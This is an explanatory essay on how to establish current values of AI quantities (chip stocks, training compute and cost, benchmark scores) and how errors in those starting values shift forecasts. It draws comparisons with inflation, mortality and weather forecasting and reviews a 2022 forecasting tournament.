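# Establishing the current values of key AI quantities before forecasting them

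## What a baseline value is

A baseline value is the level of a defined quantity at a stated date, from which a forecast starts. A demographer who projects a country's population to 2050 first needs its current population, and someone who projects the world's supply of AI chips first needs the current number of chips. The demographer can use a census, but there is none for AI. Companies keep most of the relevant figures private, so outsiders estimate them from earnings calls, satellite images and technical papers. Two careful people can publish very different numbers for what looks like the same quantity because they counted different things.

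Baseline values can be compared only if each is reported with the quantity it measures, the population or scope it covers, its unit, the date it applies to and its uncertainty.

### The five parts

One widely reported figure from the start of 2026 comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. It announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's AI computing capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips.

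H100-equivalents measure computing capacity from chips' specifications, which can differ from their performance at real work. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, an AI chip, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

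Epoch AI's count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, rather than all the chips in the world. It includes chips that have been delivered but are not yet running, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI expects the omissions to matter little, since these five designers supply the large majority of capacity and most chips are recent. The delay between delivery and operation is easier to overlook. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* draws on the same dataset and attributes over 66 percent of the capacity "in use" to Nvidia, but a count of deliveries cannot establish how much capacity is in use.

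The scope of a baseline value also depends on whether it counts chips by owner or by user. Epoch AI tracks owners and users in separate datasets because most leading developers do not own the chips they use. By one Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A table of owners would list most of that compute under cloud companies.

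A baseline value can depend on the unit used to measure it. Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips shipped by late 2025, but about two thirds of their computing power. The choice of unit also affects growth rates. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. That was 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter, but twice the computing power, because the newer chips were more powerful.

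The as-of date is the date a value describes, which is often well before anyone publishes it. The 15 million figure came out on January 8, 2026, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported, so it can hardly include deliveries after 2025. Quoting it in November 2026 as the current total would leave out most of a year's shipments, and each quarter's additions are much larger than those of a year earlier.

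The last part of a baseline value is its uncertainty. Most of Epoch AI's chip estimates come with a 90 percent interval, a range that the estimators think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. In most of these intervals, the high end is about twice the low end. For Amazon's Trainium2 chip, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives an estimate of 2.5 million units by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

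### Levels and rates, stocks and flows

Besides a baseline value, a forecast needs the current rate, which is how fast the quantity is changing when the forecast starts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, has both kinds of number. It gives a baseline value of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the capacity of the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis. It also gives a rate for the compute used to train frontier language models (the most advanced of their time), which has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

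Growth rates are estimates too. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth in training compute runs from fourfold to sixfold. An average over several years may also be a poor guide to the current rate. The computing performance that a dollar buys has risen by an average of 49 percent a year since 2023, but the same dashboard shows that it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

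A level can be either a stock or a flow. A stock is an amount that exists at a moment, such as the number of AI chips in service. Roughly 20 million had been shipped by the end of 2025, and that running total approximates the stock as long as few chips have left service. A flow is an amount per period, such as chips sold in a quarter or revenue in a year. The two are easy to confuse in a headline. "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", a finding of October 29, 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is about a flow, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. Without the word "new", it would be a claim about the stock, which can grow at a different rate. If there are 10 million chips and buyers add 2 million every quarter, sales growth is zero, but the stock grows by 80 percent in the first year.

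That doubling time is also a good example of an uncertain current rate. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

Companies often report a run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, and analysts do the same with spending. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI annualizes to close to $40 billion. Anthropic has not yet spent that much in a year, and if its spending rose steadily at the fourfold annual pace that Epoch AI reports, the four quarters ending in September total only about $26 billion.

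### The quantities

Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Epoch AI identifies the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Some forecasters prefer effective compute, which multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. The chip stock is all existing AI hardware, across every developer and purpose. Training cost is the money needed to train a model.

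The price of use is what customers pay to run a finished model, usually per million tokens (fragments of words). It is only meaningful at a fixed level of performance, because a cheap weak model and an expensive strong one are different goods.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. It also depends on the harness, the software, tools and settings through which the model takes the test. And it is a bent ruler. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

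score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of the tasks varies, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Near either end the curve flattens, so a large gain in capability may barely move the score. The model rests on the assumption that one number can capture a system's capability, which is a lot to ask of one number.

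Time horizon has no ceiling of 100 percent because it is measured in time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take that person two hours, and the model itself may take more or less time. Revenue is what AI companies take in from sales over a period. Adoption is the share of a defined population that uses AI in a defined way over a defined period. The share of firms that used any AI tool in the past two weeks and the share of workers who use a chatbot daily are both adoption rates, but they are not interchangeable.

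### One question, many answers

How much does the largest training run cost? *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. It gives these figures for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. The amounts are now out of date, but the difference between them is still instructive.

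| What the cost covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final training run: value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Hardware for the whole development, experiments included, counted the same way | $90 million |
| Buying the hardware outright | $800 million |

The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, and both are reasonable. The purchase price matters for judging which companies can afford to compete. The smaller figure matters for judging whether a model can earn back its cost, since the chips can still be used after the training run.

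Error bars don't correct for using the wrong kind of estimate. For GPT-4, the ranges for the two kinds don't overlap. Cottier and colleagues put the 90 percent interval for the first kind at 0.3 to 4 times the central value, which for GPT-4 would be roughly $12 million to $160 million. For the purchase price, the interval is 0.5 to 2 times the central value, or $400 million to $1.6 billion.

Costs can also be estimated from cloud rental prices. Across the models studied, this gave figures about twice as high, on average, as the method based on owned hardware, but the ratio varies. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated the cost from rental prices and again from the depreciation of purchased chips plus power, and got $490 million both times. The agreement is some evidence that the prices are right, but not that the amount of computing is, because both calculations start from the same 246 million chip-hours,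 a figure that rests largely on vague public statements from xAI.

The cost of developing a model also includes the work done before its final training run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, and they found that salaries and equity for research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of total development cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a much wider gap. Final runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. By that measure, total spending is about four to ten times the spending on final runs. The results differ partly because Cottier and colleagues considered the compute for one model, while Denain and Wu divided by a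 company's entire research compute budget, which also pays for basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models.

Those unreleased models make it hard to identify the "largest" model. When Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's $5 billion, it counted only the final runs of models that the company had released or announced. Cottier and colleagues also refer only to the most expensive publicly announced model. Neither figure would change if a company trained a larger model without announcing it. Which model is largest also depends on the measure. Among the models of 2023, GPT-4 cost more than Google's Gemini Ultra, which was next at $30 million, but Gemini Ultra needed the most electrical power. Google pays less for its own chips than others pay Nvidia.

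A baseline value that a forecaster can start from would read something like this: among models published up to the end of 2023, the final training run of the most expensive publicly announced model cost $40 million in 2023 dollars, counting hardware depreciation and electricity, with a 90 percent interval of about $12 million to $160 million.

The growth rate depended much less on the definition of cost than the level did. Cost grew 2.4-fold a year when measured as depreciation and electricity, and 2.5-fold when measured as either rental or purchase. A forecaster who used the wrong definition would have had nearly the right rate but a starting point wrong by up to a factor of twenty. The rate still needs its own date and scope. Cottier and colleagues measured growth since 2016, while Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year.

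### Three terms that sound alike

The word "baseline" has other uses in this field, and a single forecasting question can involve all of them. If the question is when AI systems will outperform people on a certain test, the baseline value is the best score any AI system has reached so far.

The human baseline is the score that people get on the same test. This is the older sense of "baseline" in AI evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) defines baselines as reference points for comparison. The human baseline is the score for AI systems to beat, but it doesn't show how close they are to beating it.

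A baseline forecast is a simple prediction that nothing will change or that a trend will continue, and it serves as a standard for judging more sophisticated forecasts. Cottier and colleagues started from a baseline value, GPT-4's $40 million, and extended their 2.4-fold growth trend to reach a baseline forecast of about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

A base rate is how often events of a certain kind occur across a class of past cases, whereas a baseline value describes one quantity on one date. For the question about the test, the base rate might be the share of earlier benchmarks on which AI systems overtook people within three years of publication.

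### Who collects the values, and for whom

Epoch AI supplies much of the data on compute and cost. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said in the podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (AXRP, 2024) that the work began before the institute existed. He and Pablo Villalobos were frustrated that so little of the discussion about AI was quantitative, so they took about a hundred important machine learning papers and recorded each model's size and the resources used to train it. The resulting database covered 796 models by the time Cottier and colleagues used it. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, gathers figures from many sources and published an earlier round of the cost estimates with Epoch AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures time horizons. Statistical offices such as the US Census Bureau ask firms whether they use AI.

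Forecasters need baseline values most directly for trend extrapolation, which Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, describe as the most common statistical technique. In their best example, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs from 1965 to 1995, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. Most other attempts to forecast AI have gone badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because forecasters usually tried to predict machine intelligence in general, which had no accepted measure. Chess programs had public ratings, so Russell and Norvig knew the current value from which to extrapolate.

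## How an error in the starting value carries into a forecast

If the accepted estimate of today's largest training run is half the true figure, a forecast of when training compute will reach some threshold will give too late a date. The size of the delay depends on how fast training compute is growing, not on the threshold.

### The shift in the date

If a quantity starts at X₀ and multiplies by g every year, its value after t years is

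X(t) = X₀ · g^t

Setting this equal to a target X* and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

t* = ln(X*/X₀) / ln g

Now let the forecaster use a starting value that is too low by a factor k. The waiting time becomes

ln(k · X*/X₀) / ln g = t* + ln k / ln g

If a quantity grows at a constant exponential rate, a starting value that is too low by a factor of k makes the forecast late by the time the quantity takes to grow k-fold, whatever the target. A starting value that is too high by the same factor makes the forecast early by the same amount.

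An error of a factor of 2 shifts the forecast date by one doubling time. The growth rates in the first four rows come from Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, and the last row is a hypothetical quantity that grows more slowly.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Shift if wrong by 1.5× | Wrong by 2× | Wrong by 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 3 months | 5 months | 17 months |
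| Training cost | 3.5× | 4 months | 7 months | 22 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 5 months | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1 year | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| A quantity growing 35 percent a year | 1.35× | 1.4 years | 2.3 years | 7.7 years |

When a quantity grows fast, an error in its starting value has little effect on the date it is forecast to reach a given level. A five-month shift in that date matters a great deal in a forecast about next spring but hardly at all in one about the late 2030s.

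A mistake in definition can shift a forecast by years, even when growth is fast. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and that training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, which puts a billion-dollar training run 3.7 years after GPT-4. A forecaster who mistook the $800 million purchase price of the hardware for the same kind of cost would have expected that run after three months.

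Fast growth also does not reduce the error when the question asks for an amount instead of a date. If the starting value is half the true value, the forecast for every later year will be half the true value too. A utility using that forecast to decide how much power to supply in 2029 would plan for half of what is needed, even though the forecast is only five months behind.

Some measures grow by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a starting score that is 5 points too low makes the predicted date for reaching a given score 5/14 of a year, or about four months, too late. At 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for models without reasoning, the date would be ten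 months too late.

### Old figures

If a quantity changes by a factor of g each year, a figure that is s years old is too low by a factor of g^s when used as the current value. A ten-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 3.8 at fivefold annual growth, and by a factor of 1.4 at 1.49-fold growth. If the quantity shrinks, as with a price that halves every year, g is below 1 and the old figure is too high.

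If the starting value is s years out of date, putting k = g^s into the date formula makes the forecast exactly s years late, whatever the growth rate.

A forecaster can correct for the age of a figure by projecting it from its as-of date, as long as growth has continued at the assumed rate, but growth rates can change. Quarterly additions of AI computing power, for example, grew sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold over the following year. A forecaster who took the figure for the start of 2024 and projected it a year ahead at the 2023 rate would have overestimated the additions by a factor of 2.4.

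Another difficulty with records is that they move in jumps. An old figure for the largest known training run can be exactly right until somebody announces a bigger one, and then be several times too low. The g^s rule gives only the average error to expect.

### When the starting value also sets the growth rate

So far we have assumed that the growth rate is correct. But forecasters often calculate it by comparing the present value with an earlier one, so an error in the present value makes both the starting value and the growth rate wrong.

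If a quantity rose from 10 to 50 in the past year, it grew fivefold, and at that rate it will reach 5,000 in 2.9 years. If the forecaster misreads the 10 as 20, growth appears to be 2.5-fold and the forecast becomes 5.0 years. That is more than two years too late, even though the present value is correct. If the growth rate were known, an error of a factor of 2 in the present value would shift the forecast by only five months.

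| Value a year ago, as used | Present value, as used | Growth | Years until 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | 50 (true) | 5× | 2.9 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.5× | 5.0 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.5× | 5.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 10× | 1.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 5× | 2.4 |

If the forecaster uses the present value both to calculate the growth rate and as the starting point, an error in it is worse than an error in the earlier value. A present value that is too low lowers the growth rate and also lengthens the distance to the target. In the last row, both values are twice their true values, so the error cancels out of the growth rate and only the five-month shift remains. For the same reason, Cottier and colleagues found nearly the same growth under definitions of cost that differed twentyfold in level. It is also better to take last year's and this year's figures from the same source, because any difference in counting method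 between two sources will look like growth.

A longer interval between the two readings reduces the effect of a misreading on the estimated growth rate. Over T years, an error of a factor of k in one reading changes the logarithm of the annual growth rate by ln k / T. If the earlier reading were three years old, its true value would be 0.4, and misreading it as 0.8 would give annual growth of about 4-fold and a wait of 3.3 years, less than six months too long. However, an average over a longer interval may miss a recent change in the growth rate.

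Errors in the growth rate also cause larger forecast errors over longer periods. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of training compute runs from fourfold to sixfold a year. The two ends give dates nine months apart for a hundredfold rise, and more than thirteen months apart for a thousandfold rise.

### Several uncertain inputs at once

Many starting values are products. An outsider might estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran and the operations each chip performed per hour. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and if the errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add:

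σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²

Suppose an estimate is the product of three inputs, each with a 90 percent interval from half to twice its central value. If the errors in their logarithms are independent and follow a bell curve, the product's 90 percent interval extends by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, in either direction. Multiplying the three extremes gives a factor of 8, but that happens only if all three inputs are badly wrong in the same direction. If the quantity grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3.3 corresponds to nine months of growth and a factor of 8 to more than fifteen.

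Because the errors are squared before they are added, the most uncertain input accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 3 and another by a factor of 1.2, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3.05. Knowing the second input exactly would only reduce that to a factor of 3.

The assumption that the errors are independent is questionable. If one boastful press statement gives both the number of chips and the length of the training run, both errors are probably in the same direction, and the true interval is closer to the one found by multiplying the two low values together and the two high values together.

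The same rule combines uncertainty in the starting value with uncertainty in the growth rate. After h years, the variance of the forecast's logarithm is σ₀² + h²σ_g², where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the starting value and σ_g is that of the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If the high end of the starting value is twice the low end, as in most of Epoch AI's chip estimates, and growth is between fourfold and sixfold a year, the starting value contributes more of the uncertainty for about the first 20 months and the growth rate contributes more after that. This assumes that the growth rate is constant but not known exactly. If the rate can change, it becomes the larger source of uncertainty sooner.

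### Quantities with a ceiling

Test scores and adoption rates can't exceed 100 percent. An adoption rate of 20 percent that grew by half every year would pass 100 percent within four years, so the exponential formula has to fail before then.

A share p is usually modeled with an S-shaped curve instead of growth by a constant factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the same shape to relate scores to capability. On this curve, the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1−p)), rise by a constant amount r each year. An error in the starting share therefore moves the forecast date by the difference between the true and mistaken log-odds, divided by r.

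Near zero, a logistic curve is almost exponential. With r at 1.5 a year, mistaking 2 percent for 4 percent moves the forecast date by 5.7 months, compared with 5.5 under the exponential formula. Higher up, the effect of an error depends on where it falls. A five-point error, which is small for many tests, moves the date by 1.6 months if 50 percent is mistaken for 55, but by six months if 90 is mistaken for 95.

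A forecaster can also be wrong about the ceiling, the highest score a test allows. Suppose a model scores 85 percent on a test and a tenth of the questions have faulty answer keys, so that no correct system can score above 90. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 will expect a score of 95 percent in about ten months, and that forecast will be wrong.

With a ceiling, errors in the starting level eventually fade. Two forecasts of adoption that start at 20 and 40 percent, with r at 1 a year, reach 97 and 99 percent after five years. Without a ceiling, the second forecast would still be twice the first.

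### Inflation

Other fields have measured how much a better start improves a forecast. In *Forecasting Inflation*, Faust and Wright (2013) compared many methods and found that surveys of human forecasters beat statistical models, often by a wide margin. They also tested a very crude method, which drew a smooth path from the surveyed forecasters' estimate of inflation in the current quarter to their long-run expectation. This did about as well as the survey's own forecasts for the quarters in between.

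So a good estimate of current inflation and a good guess about its long-run level contain most of what expert forecasters know about inflation. The comparison does not show how much the current estimate contributes by itself, because the forecast path depends on both.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset* (2007), comes closer to isolating it. The Greenbook was the forecast that the US Federal Reserve's staff prepared before each meeting on interest rates. The staff work hard at estimating the quarter in progress, for which few official figures exist yet. Faust and Wright took 145 Greenbooks from 1980 to 2000, together with the data as they stood on each date. They ran simple statistical models from the previous quarter's data, and then again with the Fed's estimate of the current quarter added. These are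 the typical errors of a model that predicts each series from its own past, in percentage points at an annual rate:

| Forecast | Model alone | Model with the Fed's current-quarter estimate | Greenbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator), 1 quarter ahead | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| Inflation (GDP deflator), 5 quarters ahead | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead | 2.75 | 2.66 | 2.75 |
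| GDP growth, 5 quarters ahead | 2.66 | 2.64 | 2.41 |

The more accurate starting value cut the model's inflation error by 8 percent one quarter ahead but by only 2 percent five quarters ahead. For GDP growth, the Fed's error for the current quarter was 2.17, compared with 2.77 for the model, but the Fed's advantage was gone by the next quarter. The starting value also does not explain why the Fed forecast inflation better than the model. Even with the Fed's own forecasts for three further quarters added, the model's inflation error five quarters ahead was 1.48, compared with 1.30 for the Fed's Greenbook forecasts.

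This is weaker support for good starting values than the glide path would lead one to expect, but the reason doesn't apply to most AI quantities. Inflation and GDP growth tend to drift back towards an average. If half of any departure from the average disappears each quarter, only 3 percent of a starting error survives five quarters. The stock of AI chips has no average to return to, so an error in its level persists. The growth rate of an AI quantity is more like inflation, and applying the glide path to it would mean starting at today's rate and moving gradually towards a long-run one. For inflation, there are surveys of what the long-run value should be and a central bank trying to bring it about, but no one has a comparable figure for the long-run growth of training compute.

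### Death rates

Demographers have their own name for a bad start, which is jump-off error. It comes up in the Lee-Carter method, a standard way to forecast mortality, which describes the death rate m at age x in year t as

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) · k(t)

where a is the average pattern across ages, k an index of mortality that changes from year to year, and b the sensitivity of each age to that index. The forecaster fits the model to past deaths and extends k into the future. Since the fit is a compromise over many years, the model's death rates for the last year of data can differ from the rates that people recorded in that year. A forecast that jumps off from the fitted rates is wrong before it begins.

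The obvious fix is to start from the recorded rates and use the model only for the changes. Lee and Miller (2001) proposed a variant that deals with the problem in *Evaluating the performance of the Lee-Carter method for forecasting mortality*. But Booth, Tickle and Smith explain in *Evaluation of the Variants of the Lee-Carter Method of Forecasting Mortality* that the later variants also address which years to fit and how to adjust the index k, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to the starting (jump-off) rates alone.

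*Lee-Carter mortality forecasting* (Booth, Hyndman and colleagues, 2006) tested the original Lee-Carter method and four variants or extensions on data for men and women in ten developed countries, with the years 1986 to 2000 held back to check the forecasts. All four beat the original at forecasting the logarithm of death rates, by up to 61 percent, but the five methods did not differ significantly at forecasting life expectancy. Life expectancy combines death rates at every age, so errors at different ages can offset one another. A more accurate starting value may therefore not improve the forecast of life expectancy, which is the number that matters to a pension fund.

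Nurul Aityqah and colleagues report in a conference paper on Malaysian mortality that an earlier study by Booth and others broke down the Lee-Carter method's error and found that jump-off bias was a significant part of it.

Starting a forecast from the latest observation is also risky, because anything unusual about that year carries into every forecast year. *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data* therefore judged choices of jump-off rates (the rates a forecast starts from) by their robustness as well as their accuracy, and recommended smoothing the observed rates across ages.

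An AI forecaster can make the same mistake by fitting a line through ten years of training runs and reading today's value off the line, even when the latest models are well above or below it. Otherwise the analogy is poor. Demographers in rich countries know almost exactly how many people died last year, so they can fix a jump-off error by using the data, but AI forecasters often have no such record. The same percentage error also shifts a forecast of training compute by much less time, because death rates change slowly. If a death rate falls by 2 percent a year, a starting value that is 10 percent too high puts the forecast off by almost five years. At the growth rate of training compute, a 10 percent error puts it off by about three weeks.

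### Weather

Meteorologists can change a forecast's starting conditions while keeping the model the same, an experiment that researchers in the other fields would like to run. Magnusson, Chen and colleagues did this in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations* (2019), using forecasts started every fifth day of one year. They used the European weather centre's model and the main American one, each with its own estimate of the state of the atmosphere, and ran a third model from both estimates.

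For forecasts five to seven days ahead, the European model and the third model had similar errors when both started from the European estimate of the starting conditions, although the two models are built very differently. Across both hemispheres, they did significantly better than the two forecasts that started from the American estimate. The starting conditions explained most of the differences in typical error for the large-scale pressure pattern for at least eight days, and for rain for five days. The model mattered more for bias, meaning errors that are consistently in the same direction.

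Better starting conditions explain only part of the improvement in weather forecasts. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, attributed thirty years of gains at the European centre mainly to better models, with a large contribution from better starting conditions around 2000. Magnusson and colleagues later summarized the published version of that work as finding similar contributions from the two. One difficulty is that the split depends on definitions, according to *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation Curves* (2015). Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, reported that forecast errors measured by the height of a pressure level can double in a day and a half or less, which looks like sensitivity to the starting conditions. When the errors are measured by total energy, however, most of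 the inaccuracy comes from the model.

An error in a weather forecast that doubles every day and a half is sixteen times as large after six days, but a twofold error in the number of chips is still twofold after six years of steady growth. The comparison with weather therefore overstates how much a perfect starting value could improve an AI forecast, while the comparison with GDP growth understates it.

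Magnusson and colleagues caution that a bad weather model also makes the starting values less accurate, because weather centres use a short forecast from their own model to fill in what the instruments missed. An analyst who guesses the size of an undisclosed training run by extending the trend does much the same thing, and shouldn't count the guess as evidence that the trend has continued.

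## Past AI forecasts checked against the values of their day

Some AI forecasters recorded their estimates of current values when they made their forecasts, and researchers have since produced better estimates for the same dates. Comparing the two is a way to check the forecasters' starting values, although no one can rerun the old forecasts from better ones, the way meteorologists rerun weather forecasts. One of the later estimates is uncertain enough to cast doubt on the result of this comparison.

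### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 experts, not all of them in AI. They worked in teams, argued in writing and summarized their reasons. Forecasting closed on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

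Superforecasters and experts forecast how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. OpenAI had probably already spent more than $35 million, since Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters' figure was too low on the day they gave it, as Hadshar points out in an analysis written with the institute. The question was about the largest experiment so far, so the true answer could only go up.

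It isn't certain that the forecast was already wrong, because Epoch AI's figure began as a tentative guess and the 90 percent interval around Cottier and colleagues' later figure of $40 million extends down to about $12 million. But $35 million looks much worse for the end of 2024. Growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's release, the $40 million would have reached about $190 million by then.

The teams' written reasons help explain the low number. One team thought that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. A third expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from earlier in 2022, because developers were running short of text to train on. Many forecasters multiplied what they believed to be the current cost by a modest factor.

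Going from $10 million to $35 million is a 3.5-fold increase. The same increase from $50 million gives $175 million, which is close to the trend. A forecaster who reasoned this way had a sensible view of the next two years but a bad starting value.

### What they could have looked up

The forecasters could not have looked up GPT-4's cost, because OpenAI didn't release the model until March 2023 and the first estimates of its cost came out that year.

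The forecasters could still have allowed for a large secret run, because the question's rules counted unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, who had made her own forecast of training costs two years earlier, expected the most expensive run at any time to be an unreleased one, costing two to eight times as much as the largest released one. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found no sign of this possibility in the forecasters' reasoning, and could not tell whether they disagreed with it, overlooked it or misunderstood the rules. Multiplying the forecasters' $35 million by two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, a range that includes the trend value.

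Forecasters had less excuse for their errors about chip prices, which were public. Another question was about the lowest price of computing power from a widely used processor. Some forecasters used old price data and predicted that the cheapest computing in 2024 would cost more than it already did in 2022. The superforecasters' median for 2024 comes to 7×10^17 operations per dollar. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the operations a dollar could buy was already outside their 90 percent interval.

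Cotra's forecast for 2025 was 3.8×10^18 operations per dollar, more than five times the tournament's figure, but the two use different prices. The tournament's figure is based on a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's allows for large companies paying a half or a third as much. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap, which is true if the discount is closer to threefold than to twofold. Even a threefold discount leaves some of the gap unexplained, and the old price data are an obvious possible cause.

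When Cotra updated her 2020 forecast in 2022, she gave three reasons why its starting price for computation had been too high. She had based it on Nvidia's V100 chip, although the A100 was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, although large companies paid two to three times less. And she had assumed that developers would get a third of a chip's theoretical speed, but they later got about half. If the three corrections multiply, they lower the starting price by a factor of 6 to 13.5. The first two concern what was already true in 2020.

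One question asked how much less compute an image classifier would need to reach the same accuracy as AlexNet, a 2012 model. OpenAI had published a table showing a 44-fold improvement, last updated in May 2019. One team extended the trend from 44 as if it were the value for 2020, which gave 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. On another team, the lowest forecasts came from someone who had tried to allow for the long periods without improvement in the table. But the table could not show any improvement after May 2019, because it had not been updated since. If efficiency had kept doubling every 16 months, the historical pace in the table, the figure of 44 was too low by a factor of about six when the tournament closed. One team did notice that another website listed newer models that seemed to need far less compute.

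Cotra's spending forecast erred in the other direction and was too high. In 2020 she forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. The largest known run, Grok 4, came out that year, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million. Part of the reason for her error may be an influential 2018 OpenAI blog post, which reported that the compute in the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Later work with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year, and by 2022 Cotra had lowered her estimate of the chance of a $1 billion run. Still, her 2020 forecast was off by a factor of only about two, while the superforecasters, who answered later about an earlier date, were off by a factor of about five if the trend value for 2024 is right.

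### Whether the starting value mattered

It may have mattered very little for the questions most people care about. In May 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, an interactive model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive by combining an estimate of the compute required with assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms. The tournament defined transformative AI as AI that raises world output in some year more than 15 percent above its previous peak. Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's default assumptions with the tournament's forecasts wherever the tournament had asked a comparable question.

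| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median year of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The starting cost had very little effect on the result. Growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by the rate of algorithmic progress, and the forecasters' range for each did not overlap with Epoch AI's. Although the experts started from the same $60 million as Epoch AI, their median date was 16 years later.

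This is close to what the date-shift formula predicts. A starting value of $35 million instead of $60 million is too low by a factor of 1.7. Spending growth of 34 to 91 percent a year would make up that difference in 10 to 22 months, and improvements in hardware and algorithms shorten the delay further. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date by 29 years.

However, Hadshar's test changes one input and holds the others fixed, while a forecaster's beliefs about those inputs are connected. A forecaster who thinks training costs have been stuck at $10 million for years has a low starting value and, for the same reason, thinks spending is hardly growing. Some teams wrote that growth might already be slowing down and that technology companies were cutting costs. If these forecasters had known about GPT-4, they would probably have raised both the starting value and the growth rate.

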